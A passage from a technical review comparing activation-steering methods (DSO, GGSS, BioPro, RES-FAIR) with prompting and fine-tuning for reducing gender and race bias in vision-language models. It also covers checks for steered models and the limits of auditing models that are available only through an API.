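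### How DSO learns what to change

DSO acts on LayerNorms, small components that rescale a token's vector before an attention or MLP layer receives it. If h is a LayerNorm's output, then

new h = h + λ × (a ⊙ h + b)

Here a and b are learned vectors of the same length as h, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and λ is the strength. Every LayerNorm in the language model has its own a and b.

When h is again (3, 4) and λ = 1, setting a = (−1, 0) and b = (0, 0) gives (0, 4), the same result as projecting out the first coordinate. Setting a = (0, 0) and b = (−1, 0) gives (2, 4), the same result as subtracting a fixed vector. DSO can combine the two operations and use different amounts for each entry. But the vector a rescales each entry separately, so one such step can't project out a direction spread over many entries.

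To learn a and b, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 600 ambiguous pairs, in which both people have the occupation in the question. The model picks a person and receives a reward:

reward = −1 if the pick follows the model's majority tendency for that occupation, +1 otherwise

Suppose the model picks the man in 70% of doctor pairs. Picking the man then gets a reward of −1 and picking the woman gets +1, so the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, the negative of the gap for doctors. If the model starts to pick the woman more than half the time, the signs swap. When every occupation has the same number of examples, the average reward across occupations is therefore the negative of per-occupation bias, which is the average size of the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped picks.

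The full training problem adds a penalty and a limit:

maximise: average reward − α × (Σ|a| + Σ|b|)

subject to: KL(steered model, original model) ≤ δ

The penalty pushes entries of a and b toward zero, so DSO changes fewer neurons. The limit restricts how far the steered model's answers can diverge from the original model's, which should protect its other abilities.

In practice, the researchers set α to one millionth and did not enforce the limit. They found that bias kept falling as the divergence grew, and saw no sign that the model was exploiting a flaw in the reward. But the reward depends only on ambiguous pairs, so it doesn't measure whether the model is getting worse at recognizing occupations.

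They also prove that average accuracy on another test can change by at most ½ × √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence on that test. If the divergence is 0.02, accuracy changes by at most 10 percentage points. Above 2, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the change. On the bias task, the divergence in Gemma-3-4B reached 64.

A user can still limit the damage by lowering λ. DSO trains a and b at λ = 1, and any value between 0 and 1 works afterwards without retraining.

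### What DSO achieves

The main test used pairs from SocialCounterfactuals and questions about occupations, such as "Who is the doctor?" Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared DSO with a prompt that tells the model to be unbiased and with the two vector-adding methods, CAA and ITI. The table shows the bias for each occupation as a percentage.

| Model | Unsteered | Prompt | CAA | ITI | DSO, moderate | DSO, full |
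|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 | 32.8 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 23.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.2 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 24.6 | 23.4 |

"Moderate" is a strength between 0.2 and 0.8, chosen for each model to keep its score on MMMU, a test of general ability, within one standard error of the original. CAA and ITI each ran at the strength that gave the lowest bias without breaking the model.

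The amount of accuracy lost with DSO varies a lot between models. The next table shows accuracy on unambiguous pairs, where only one person has the job, and on MMMU. Each cell lists the scores without steering, at moderate strength and at full strength.

| Model | Unambiguous pairs (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.7 / 95.1 / 94.0 | 41.3 / 39.9 / 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.5 / 95.7 / 80.0 | 46.0 / 44.9 / 37.7 |
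| Gemma-3-4B | 92.4 / 90.5 / 82.8 | 40.2 / 41.0 / 39.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.4 / 95.9 / 95.4 | 46.7 / 48.1 / 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 94.8 / 94.2 / 88.0 | 37.0 / 40.0 / 36.6 |

Gemma-3-12B had the best result: steering at full strength removed over 40% of its bias with no measurable loss of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a strength of 0.2 is the better choice. It cuts bias from 25.8% to 15.4% and lowers each test score by about one point, while full strength reduces bias further but lowers accuracy far more.

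The 8.7% that remains at full strength may be close to the lowest score the test can give. The standard error of the stereotype gap, 0.8 to 0.9 points, implies roughly 14,000 test pairs. If these pairs covered 100 occupations, a model that chose at random would still score about 7%.

CAA and ITI both raised bias in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but by less than two standard errors, so the safer conclusion is that they didn't help. ITI reduced bias in the 3B model, but the model's MMMU score fell from 41.3% to 30.5%. DSO reached nearly the same bias with a much smaller drop in MMMU score.

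CAA may have performed poorly partly because the researchers built its vectors by contrasting stereotyped examples with counter-stereotyped ones. The stereotyped choice is the man for doctors but the woman for nurses, so much of the gender signal may cancel when the examples are averaged. Such a vector can push the model toward counter-stereotyped answers in general without balancing any one occupation.

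### Hiring, other pictures and other groups

The ranking is less clear on hiring questions. On pairs from GenderBias-VL, ITI cut bias in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 33.1% to 16.6%, close to DSO's 15.3%. In Llama-3.2-11B, the unbiased-person prompt cut bias from 14.8% to 8.4%, while DSO cut it only to 12.4%. However, the prompt also lowered accuracy on unambiguous pairs from 93.7% to 87.2%, while DSO barely changed it. CAA had its worst result on the SocialCounterfactuals version of the hiring question, where it raised bias in Gemma-3-12B from 36.7% to 65.4%.

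Some of the GenderBias-VL results for CAA look like copying errors. On both the occupation and hiring questions, Gemma-3-12B with CAA has the same bias score and stereotype gap as Gemma-3-4B with CAA, although the two unsteered models differ.

DSO lowered per-occupation bias in all 20 combinations of model, dataset and question, but its effect on accuracy varied widely. On SocialCounterfactuals, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended with 9.1% bias on the hiring question and lost 1.3 points of accuracy, but it lost 16.5 points on the question of who has the job. On GenderBias-VL, both Gemma models lost more than 20 points on the occupation question. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much of this variation comes from the task and how much from chance in training.

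They also tested four rewordings of the occupation prompt on two models, and bias fell as steering strength increased, much as it did with the original wording. They describe no test on occupations left out of training. A learned change could balance the occupations it was trained on but reduce bias less for others. This risk matters more for DSO than for methods whose vectors don't depend on the score.

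The CVPR supplement extends the reward to more than two groups. The group that the model picks most often for an occupation gets −1, the group it picks least often gets +1, and any other group gets 0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested race in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and bias fell steadily as they raised the steering strength. This experiment balanced only Black and white workers, so it doesn't test the reward on more than two groups.

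### What the reward leaves out

The two-group reward gives +1 for any answer that doesn't follow the majority tendency, including "both" or a refusal, so a model could raise its reward by not choosing a group. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that VLMs answered "both" less than 1% of the time, and less than 5% when the prompt explicitly allowed it, so such answers probably have little effect on the VLM results.

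It may have affected the text-only models they also steered, which had to work out which worker a pronoun referred to. At full steering strength, Qwen2.5-3B's per-occupation bias fell from 60.4% to 5.9%, and its accuracy on unambiguous sentences apparently rose from 88.5% to 99.7%. But it also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of those sentences, up from 13.6%. The 99.7% and 45.6% figures can both be right only if accuracy excludes the "don't know" answers. If those answers count as wrong, accuracy fell from about 76% to 54%. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar drop in bias and, scored the same way, a smaller drop in accuracy, from about 87% to 82%.

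Simpler steering with fixed vectors has had weak results in VLMs but works better in text-only models. CAA lowered bias in Qwen2.5-3B from 60.4% to 34.1%. *Shifting Perspectives* (2026) tuned a separate vector for each kind of bias and improved scores on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, by an average of 12.8%. Its vectors beat prompting in every comparison.

### How GGSS rotates an activation

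GGSS acts on the visual tokens as they leave the projector, before the language model combines them with the question. Sun and colleagues found the directions to remove in three steps:

1. They showed the model FOCUS pictures, in which only the face changes, and averaged the visual tokens of each picture into one vector of length 1.
2. For each set of pictures that differ only in race, they measured how far each vector lies from the set's average.
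3. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and kept four directions for the five races. For gender they kept one.

The chosen directions form the bias subspace. For the test on nurses and doctors, the researchers found the gender direction using only cooks, lawyers and teachers, so the test applied it to new occupations.

When the model processes a new picture, GGSS measures the size s of each token's component in the bias subspace. A gate then decides how strongly to steer that token:

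g = 0.3 + 0.7 × sigmoid(5 × (s − m) / σ)

The sigmoid is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and m and σ are the median and standard deviation of s over the FOCUS pictures. The gate is 0.65 for a token at the median, nearly 1 for a token one standard deviation above it, and about 0.3 for a token one standard deviation below it.

GGSS then rotates the token toward a version of itself without the bias component. The rotation covers a fraction α × g of the angle between the two, where α is the strength, and keeps the token's length unchanged.

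Suppose the first coordinate again measures gender, and (0, 1) is the average direction of the pictures. Projection turned (3, 4) into (0, 4), but rotating it fully to the average direction gives (0, 5). Rotating it halfway gives about (1.6, 4.7), which still has length 5.

If α × g is more than 1, the rotation goes past the target. When the product is 1.5, (3, 4) becomes about (−1.6, 4.7), so the gender component changes sign instead of disappearing. This happened in Qwen3-VL-4B, where the researchers chose α = 1.5 and the average gate was 0.85, so the typical token rotated about 1.3 times as far as needed to remove the component.

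The gate was also less selective than its purpose suggests. In Qwen3-VL-4B, 72% of tokens had a gate value above 0.9 and only 14% had one below 0.4, although Sun and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of tokens carries demographic information. This happened because m and σ come from picture averages, and single tokens tend to have larger bias components than those averages.

### GGSS against ten baselines

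The comparison used three bias tests. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question about a person's salary, and the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of its answers across races. In the second, the model is given two versions of the same person and chooses which has the higher income. In the third, the model identifies a person as a nurse or a doctor, and the score is the accuracy gap between men and women.

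The ten baselines were versions of INLP, LEACE, Bend-VLM, and a method that classifies a picture's group and subtracts that group's average shift. All acted on the same projector layer as GGSS. The "spherical" versions keep each activation's length. The table shows the average change in bias for GGSS and the strongest baselines.

| Method | Pixtral-12B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
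|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGSS | −55% | −90% | −80% | −60% |
| INLP, spherical | −31% | −86% | −78% | −49% |
| LEACE, spherical | −71% | −45% | −52% | −26% |
| LEACE with GGSS's gate and rotation | −72% | −84% | −67% | −31% |
| Bend-VLM, length not kept | −37% | −32% | −30% | −25% |

LEACE reduced bias more than GGSS on Pixtral, although Sun and colleagues state that GGSS reduced it most on all four models. GGSS was more consistent and had the best average across the four. It led spherical INLP by 4 and 2 percentage points on the LLaVA models, which is too little to rank the two methods.

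INLP lowered Pixtral's score on MMStar, a test of general ability, by 6.1 points under race steering. GGSS kept every model within 0.6 points of its original score.

Spherical Bend-VLM reduced the salary divergence in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna to zero, but apparently by breaking the model, whose MMStar score fell from 37.3% to 2.9%. The researchers suggest that a method built for CLIP may not transfer well to a generative VLM.

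A fairness instruction in the prompt cut the salary divergence by 66% in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral but raised it by 85% in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction left that divergence almost unchanged and widened the nurse-doctor gap by 13%.

### Which part of GGSS does the work

Sun and colleagues removed the gate, the rotation, or both to separate their effects. All four variants below start from counterfactual faces.

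| Variant | Pixtral-12B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −30% | −41% | −65% | −60% |
| Projection with gate | −18% | −86% | −68% | −62% |
| Projection with length kept | −57% | −90% | −75% | −53% |
| GGSS | −55% | −90% | −80% | −60% |

Projection that preserves length comes within 7 points of GGSS on every model and does slightly better than GGSS on Pixtral, so a researcher could leave out the gate with little loss. Much of the benefit may come from the counterfactual faces, which both GGSS and these simpler variants use.

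Keeping the length clearly helped only on Pixtral, where the versions that didn't keep it reduced bias less and lowered the MMStar score by 6.3 points. On the three smaller models, the differences were within sampling error. The researchers conclude that keeping the length matters more as models grow. But Pixtral is the only model of its size in the test and comes from a different family, so its design could equally be the reason.

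In one ablation, the gate looks more useful than this. On the salary question, Qwen3-VL-4B's divergence (multiplied by 1,000) was 14.65 without steering, 5.61 with GGSS without the gate, and 2.41 with full GGSS. But the researchers tried 12 gate settings on this question, and the one they use scored best. The other 11 scored between 4.07 and 10.97. Ordinary subtraction with the same gate, followed by restoring the length, scored 1.51, so the exact path of the rotation doesn't seem to matter here.

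### How far the percentages can be trusted

Sun and colleagues tried five steering strengths for each method and model, and reported results for the one with the lowest average bias. This treats the methods alike but makes all the reductions look larger, because the strength was chosen on the same tests used to report the results. As a check, they chose the strength using half of the people and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

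| Model | Main result | Held-out halves |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | −55% | −27% and −34% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | −90% | −51% and −50% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | −80% | −78% and −94% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −60% | −34% and −41% |

Bias fell in every half, which is good evidence that GGSS has a real effect. The choice of strength can't fully explain why the reductions were smaller than in the main test. For Qwen3-VL-4B, both halves selected the same strength as the main test, and the reductions were still much smaller. A likely cause is that noise inflates the remaining bias more when there are fewer pictures, so the reduction depends partly on the size of the test.

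The 80% and 90% averages for the two LLaVA models also cover fewer tests, only the salary question and the nurse-doctor test. Both models started with a score of zero on the income comparison, so a percentage change is undefined there. A zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model is fair, because a model that always picks the picture in the same position would also score zero if the test balances the positions.

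The nurse-doctor test appears to use only 40 pictures of each gender, since nearly all of its gaps are multiples of 1/40. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, the gap fell from 24/40 to 1/40, which is far too large a change to be noise. But a model that answers "nurse" for everyone would also have no gap, and the researchers don't report how accurate the steered models were on this test.

In all three tests, the models answer with a letter or a word. In another test, they read a chief executive's biography next to a photograph and suggested a salary. With GGSS, the gender gap in suggested salaries shrank from $88,000 to $55,000 in Qwen3-VL-4B and from $144,000 to $33,000 in Pixtral. The test used only ten biographies, and the confidence intervals overlap. The models steered with DSO wrote a reason for each choice, but the bias scores depend only on the choice. Neither method has been shown to reduce stereotypes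 in captions, stories or longer conversations.

Both teams also test a narrow range of attributes. They treat gender as having two values, and neither tests age or disability. Sun and colleagues steer race and gender separately, so it is unknown whether removing both at once would work or disturb the model more. Both sets of results come from the teams that designed the methods, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

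### Losing the ability to report race or gender

MMStar can't show whether a steered model still recognizes race and gender, because few of its questions depend on them. Sun and colleagues therefore asked the models directly what race or gender a person appeared to be. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B when they steered the attribute in question:

| Strength (α) | Race recognized | Salary divergence × 1,000 | Gender recognized | Nurse-doctor gap |
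|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 14.65 | 97.5% | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 76.2% | 6.54 | 96.3% | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 20.0% | 5.10 | 42.5% | 0.175 |

At the steering strength used in the main comparison, the model did no better than chance at recognizing race (five options) or gender (two options). A visually impaired user could not rely on it to tell them whether the person at the door was a man or a woman.

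For race, this loss is mostly avoidable. A strength of 0.5 cut the salary divergence by 55% and lowered recognition by only four points. For gender, none of the strengths shown greatly reduced bias while preserving recognition, and the nurse-doctor gap barely changed at 0.5. The large reduction in gender bias coincided with the loss of gender recognition, and the simplest explanation is that the language model no longer received a usable gender signal.

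The researchers describe GGSS as "debiasing, not blanket removal" because the model can still report the attribute they didn't steer. This held in most cases, but in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, steering race lowered gender recognition from 93.8% to 81.2%.

They recommend a lower strength, or no steering, for tasks that need the attribute. The application would have to detect these tasks itself, because GGSS makes the same change whatever the question. DSO acts inside the language model, where activations can depend on the question, so it could in principle preserve direct answers about gender, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test this.

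### Where the two methods intervene

Neither team used causal tracing to choose where to steer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues steered every LayerNorm in the language model because earlier work had found LayerNorms the most effective place for this kind of change. Sun and colleagues steered at the last layer of the projector for all methods. They made some comparisons with other layers but call them preliminary and advise against relying on them.

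DSO's training penalty favours changing few neurons, but it did little to narrow down where the bias is located. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed about 60% of the LayerNorm neurons to keep nearly the full reduction in bias, and with 40% the bias rose slightly. Their claim that DSO changes less than 0.005% of the model's parameters is true mainly because LayerNorms are so small. Their released code includes an option to keep only the strongest changes, which would let others test how few are enough.

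No study has compared the two methods. GGSS's baselines also don't include PAR and DeBiasLens, which already existed for generative VLMs. A direct comparison of the two methods would need to separate the effect of the steering rule from the effect of its location, for instance by applying the same rule in the projector and in several language layers.

It would also help to test random changes of the same size, which neither team did. This kind of control cast doubt on DeBiasLens's gender features. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a text-only study of how models guess a drug's use from part of its name, compared a learned direction in layer 8 with a random direction in the same layer and with a learned direction in layer 23, where causal effects were weak. These controls supported the conclusion that the effect was specific to the learned direction in layer 8.

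## Judging a steered model against prompting and retraining

A developer can also reduce a VLM's bias by rewriting the prompt or retraining the model, so steering is worth the trouble only if it works better. Comparing the methods requires deciding what the model should have answered. When a user asks "Who is the doctor?" about a picture of a man and a woman who are both doctors, Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat a model as fair if it picks each equally often. That standard is sensible when the model has to choose one person, but a human would probably reply that both are doctors or ask which one the user means. If the user asks whether a stranger in a portrait is good at planning, the best answer is that the picture doesn't show it. If a blind user asks for a description of a woman on a bicycle, a fair answer can mention that she is a woman.

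### Noticing that a question is ambiguous

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, tried to make models notice when a question could refer to several people or things. Their questions, such as "What is the man holding?" about a picture with several men, don't concern social bias, but the question about the two doctors is ambiguous in the same way. A good response to an ambiguous question asks for clarification on one dataset, ClearVQA, and gives an answer for each possible person or object on the other, AQuA. Clear questions should get a direct answer.

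One study added CAA steering vectors in layers 20 to 24 of three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Steering alone had little effect. On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering, 44% with a written instruction, and 92% with both. But the combination also affected answers to clear questions. Averaged over models and datasets, the models asked for clarification or listed alternatives for 86% of the ambiguous questions and 66% of the clear ones.

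AmbiSteer keeps the instruction and adds a classifier that predicts from Qwen3-VL's activations whether a question is ambiguous. AmbiSteer adds the vector if the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. The rate of unwanted responses to clear questions fell to 17%, while the rate of wanted responses to ambiguous ones fell only to 74%.

On test sets with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, the models handled 62% appropriately with the instruction alone, 59% when constant steering was added, and 77% with AmbiSteer. The main comparison doesn't include the simpler option of giving the instruction only when the classifier detects ambiguity. This might work nearly as well for Molmo2, which already responded strongly to the instruction.

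Listing the alternatives also gives a model more chances to be wrong. For each model, a human annotator checked answers to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions and found that 9 to 16 answers listed the alternatives as intended but got facts about the picture wrong.

### When gender belongs in the answer

*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a method removes gendered words from captions only when the person's gender is unclear. The test used 3,410 COCO photographs in which annotators could not tell a person's gender, for instance because the person faced away, and 10,780 in which they could. A caption should avoid words like "man" in the first group and keep them in the second.

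BioPro finds two gender directions from 5,000 pairs of SocialCounterfactuals pictures. It projects them out only if the picture's component along the main direction is small, since pictures with a clearly visible gender tend to have a large one. The comparison prompts instructed the model not to assign a gender when the picture is ambiguous. The table shows the percentage of captions with a gender word.

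| Method | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| First prompt | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| Second prompt | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| Projection, all pictures | 20.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 55.5 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |

The prompts removed the most gender words from captions of pictures where the person's gender was unclear, but they also removed many from captions where it was clear. In LLaVA-1.5, applying projection to every picture did about the same as the first prompt, so BioPro's advantage in that model comes from choosing which pictures to apply projection to.

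BioPro is still not very selective. Because pictures where the gender is clear are three times as common in this collection as those where it isn't, BioPro removed gender words from more captions where they belonged than from captions where they didn't, by nearly three to one in LLaVA-1.5 and about seven to one in LLaVA-NeXT. A developer should know this ratio, though the method can still be useful because an invented gender may do more harm than a missing one. The score also counts any gender word, so a caption that calls a woman "a man" counts as keeping her gender.

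Lin and colleagues also applied the method to image generators, which can't leave gender out when they draw a person. For prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a banker", one gender made up 93.2% of the pictures from the generator FLUX.1-dev. Projection alone lowered this share only to 92.1%. The share fell to 67.8% when they also pushed the prompts' representations toward the less common gender. So a method that helps a model leave gender out may do almost nothing to balance the results when the model has to choose one.

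### Five alternatives to steering

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, provide the broadest comparison of prompting and retraining. They showed models portraits without any sign of an occupation and asked whether the person had a certain trait or skill, or would suit a certain job. The options were "yes", "no" and "unsure". They counted a question as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women. Then they tried five methods on five models:

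- Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the language model's layers.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each weight matrix. In a later comparison by An and colleagues, it trained 302 million parameters, against 6,980 million for full fine-tuning.
- Prompt tuning trains 20 vectors and inserts them at the start of the prompt.
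- Pruning deletes attention heads and parts of MLP layers that matter for the bias but not much for general ability.
- Prompt engineering adds an instruction not to judge people by characteristics such as gender or race.

All except prompt engineering used the same training objective:

loss = |P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half, using different photographs and wordings. The first three columns show the percentage of biased questions, and the last three show the change in scores on general tests.

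| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | – | – | – |
| Prompt engineering | 80 | 40 | 41 | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning 10% | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| LoRA | 56 | 22 | 38 | −10% | −14% | −5% |

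LoRA has the best balance between reducing bias and preserving ability for most purposes. It removed about a third of the biased questions on traits and occupations and half of those on skills, with much less damage than pruning or prompt tuning. It probably does less damage because it can change each weight matrix only in a limited number of directions, though the researchers didn't test this. They recommend full fine-tuning if a developer wants a larger reduction in bias and can accept a larger loss of ability. For occupations alone, the written instruction did nearly as well as LoRA, with a smaller loss of ability on MME.

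The averages don't show that both kinds of fine-tuning made one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, more biased. It had been the least biased of the five. InternVL2-8B, which had been the most biased, improved most, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of its bias on skills and occupations.

The training objective is also questionable because it rewards a model for giving "yes" and "no" equal probability, even though the evidence supports "unsure". In the examples that Girrbach and colleagues show, the trained models spread their probability over all three options, so they treat men and women equally but answer almost at random. This may be because they learned to treat the answer letters alike.

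### Steering compared directly with fine-tuning

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not compare DSO with fine-tuning, and Riedler and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, but two other teams have made the comparison.

An and colleagues compared DeBiasLens, their method of switching off sparse-autoencoder features, with the same five alternatives. They combined the reduction in bias and the loss of ability into one score, where higher is better. DeBiasLens scored 1.54 at its usual strength, compared with 1.35 for the written instruction, 1.30 for LoRA and 1.29 for full fine-tuning. But pruning 5% of the model scored 1.53, almost the same as DeBiasLens. The highest score, 1.60, was for DeBiasLens at full strength, which lowers general ability considerably, so the score seems to give little weight to that loss. Training the autoencoder also took 1.42 GPU-hours, compared with 0.32 for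 LoRA.

Lan and colleagues made a more detailed comparison. The fluctuation they found between layers, which they call the "fairness seesaw", also occurs between two points within a layer: the vector that enters it and the vector after attention. Their steering method, RES-FAIR, tries to make use of these differences:

1. Take the vector at each point and check which answer the model would give if that vector went straight to the output.
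2. Label the vector "fair" if the answer treats the groups as equal, and "biased" otherwise.
3. Average the vectors with each label to get a fair direction and a biased direction for the layer.
4. While the model runs, project out the biased direction and strengthen the fair one.

The experiments can't have used the formula for step 4 exactly as printed. It keeps only the activation's component along the fair direction, which would erase the information about the picture and the question. Yet accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images, fell by at most 0.3 points. The code probably adds the fair component to the activation instead.

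They compared RES-FAIR with plain LoRA and with a stronger training method. The latter combines DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with a penalty for uneven probabilities. The test was again their question about which gender does a better job, where "both" counts as fair. These are the percentages of fair answers about gender on PAIRS, a set of matched pictures:

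| Model | Unmodified | LoRA | DPO with penalty | RES-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55 | 57 | 64 | 68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77 | 68 | 70 | 84 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70 | 73 | 80 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 86 |

RES-FAIR also gave the most fair answers in the other 12 comparisons, which covered race and a second dataset. This is the best direct evidence that steering can beat fine-tuning on a bias test, but it is limited. Both training methods made LLaVA-NeXT less fair, which suggests better settings could have improved their results. PAIRS covers only 44 concepts. A direction that only made the word "both" more likely would also score well here, but it would harm answers about pictures in which only one person has the job.

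Lan and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities of the male and female answers were from an even split. LoRA moved them further from even in all 16 comparisons, including those where it produced more fair answers. A model can therefore learn to say "both" more often while its preference between the male and female answers becomes stronger, so counting "both" answers isn't enough to judge its bias. RES-FAIR brought the probabilities closer to even in every comparison, though DPO with the penalty did slightly better in five.

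### Bias that retraining leaves encoded

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, examined this gap between answers and internal associations in three text-only models. They gave each model neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and had another model classify each continuation as female, male or neutral. For one occupation,

expressed bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

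With 60 female, 10 male and 30 neutral continuations, the score is 0.5. It is zero if all continuations are neutral or if half are female and half male, so it doesn't favour either idea of fairness.

To measure encoded bias, they projected the activation at the end of the same opening onto a gender direction, taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man". They then measured how far apart the occupations lay along this direction and compared that spread with the spread along 200 random directions. Occupations with a stronger female association inside the model also tended to get more female continuations.

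In one study, LoRA fine-tuning on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias lowered the bias that models expressed, but the associations remained measurable in their activations. Asking a model to describe a person as people would have in the 1950s brought the bias back. Projecting out the gender direction indicated that the remaining associations contributed to its return. The improvement on structured tests did not always carry over to story writing.

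*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) found an even sharper split in older text-only models, where debiasing sometimes increased the encoded bias while reducing bias in the output. Encoded gender becomes a risk when a different prompt can turn it back into a stereotype. Steering carries the same risk if it acts only on the last step before the answer, so a prompt like the one about the 1950s is a useful test for steered models too.

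### An acceptance test

A developer can run the same checks on the steered model, on the original model with a good prompt, and on a version trained with LoRA. Each check detects a different failure:

1. Use occupations and pictures that played no part in building the method, preferably from a second dataset. This detects a change that works only for familiar jobs or one style of picture. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the same model's gender bias can vary between datasets and tasks.
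2. Measure an attribute that the method wasn't meant to change, such as race when steering gender. This detects displaced bias, as when switching off age features in CLIP increased racial skew.
3. Ask for captions and stories as well as forced choices. This detects a model that is fair only in the test's format. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked LLaVA what faceless delivery drivers were doing, it described 80% of them as male without being asked about gender.
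4. Test general ability, and include pairs in which only one person has the job. This detects a model that looks fair because it no longer recognizes what is in the picture. The test must be large enough: with 600 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a two-point loss could easily go unnoticed.
5. Count refusals, "unsure" answers and unreadable output separately. This detects a model that lowers its bias score by not answering. In text-only models, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr found that instruction tuning mainly teaches abstention, and that small models can become less fair when they have to choose.
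6. Ask directly about the attribute in pictures where it is visible. This detects the loss of information that a user may need, which happened to Qwen3-VL-4B under strong GGSS steering.
7. Choose the layer and strength on one set of people and occupations, then report results on another. This detects gains that come from picking the luckiest setting.

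## What can be done when a model is available only through an API

A developer can run most checks in the acceptance test on a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude, because they need only the model's answers. The model's API (application programming interface) takes text and images and returns a reply, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Patching, ablation and activation steering need the model's activations, which an ordinary API doesn't return.

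### What each level of access allows

| Access | Behavioural tests | Patching and ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Yes, by counting answers | No | Only through the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Yes, with finer measurements | No | Only through the prompt |
| Returned embeddings | Yes, for search and classification | Only on the final vector | Only on the final vector |
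| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, before and after training | No | No, but training can change behaviour |
| Remote access to internals | Yes | If the interface supports it | If the interface supports it |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Auditors usually call the access in the first row "black-box", the access in the last row "white-box", and the levels in between "grey-box", but their definitions vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) excludes fine-tuning from grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes it. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors could read and change.

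Token probabilities are more useful than they may seem, because they reveal the logit difference that patching studies use:

log P(doctor) − log P(nurse) = logit(doctor) − logit(nurse)

A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the same total, which cancels here. In the earlier example of the man and woman in scrubs, two queries would be enough to measure the face's total effect of 1.5, but not how much of that effect passes through any one component.

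If the API returns only text, the user has to ask the same question many times to estimate how likely each answer is. If a changed face lowers the logit difference from 6 to 4, the number of "nurse" replies rises from about 2 or 3 in 1,000 to 18. A test with 100 replies could easily miss that increase. Access to probabilities helps less if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the answer then depends on reasoning that varies from run to run.

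APIs return different outputs depending on the provider, the model, and sometimes whether the input is text or an image. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes an API that selects from fixed options and scores text and images against a rubric. This API suits forced-choice tests, but a selected option alone gives no more detail than a one-word reply.

### Why answers cannot identify a component

Suppose two models both give a logit difference of 2.0 for the man in scrubs and 0.5 for the woman. In the first model, the vision encoder scores the man as more doctor-like, and the language model passes on both scores unchanged. In the second, the encoder scores both people at 1.25 and separately records gender as +1 or −1, and the language model adds 0.75 times the gender signal. If the two models' outputs match on every picture, no number of queries can tell them apart. Removing the gender signal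 would put both people at 1.25 in the second model, but the first has no separate gender signal to remove.

Weng and colleagues state this limit for their own mediation method, which applies mainly to white-box models because it changes internal components.

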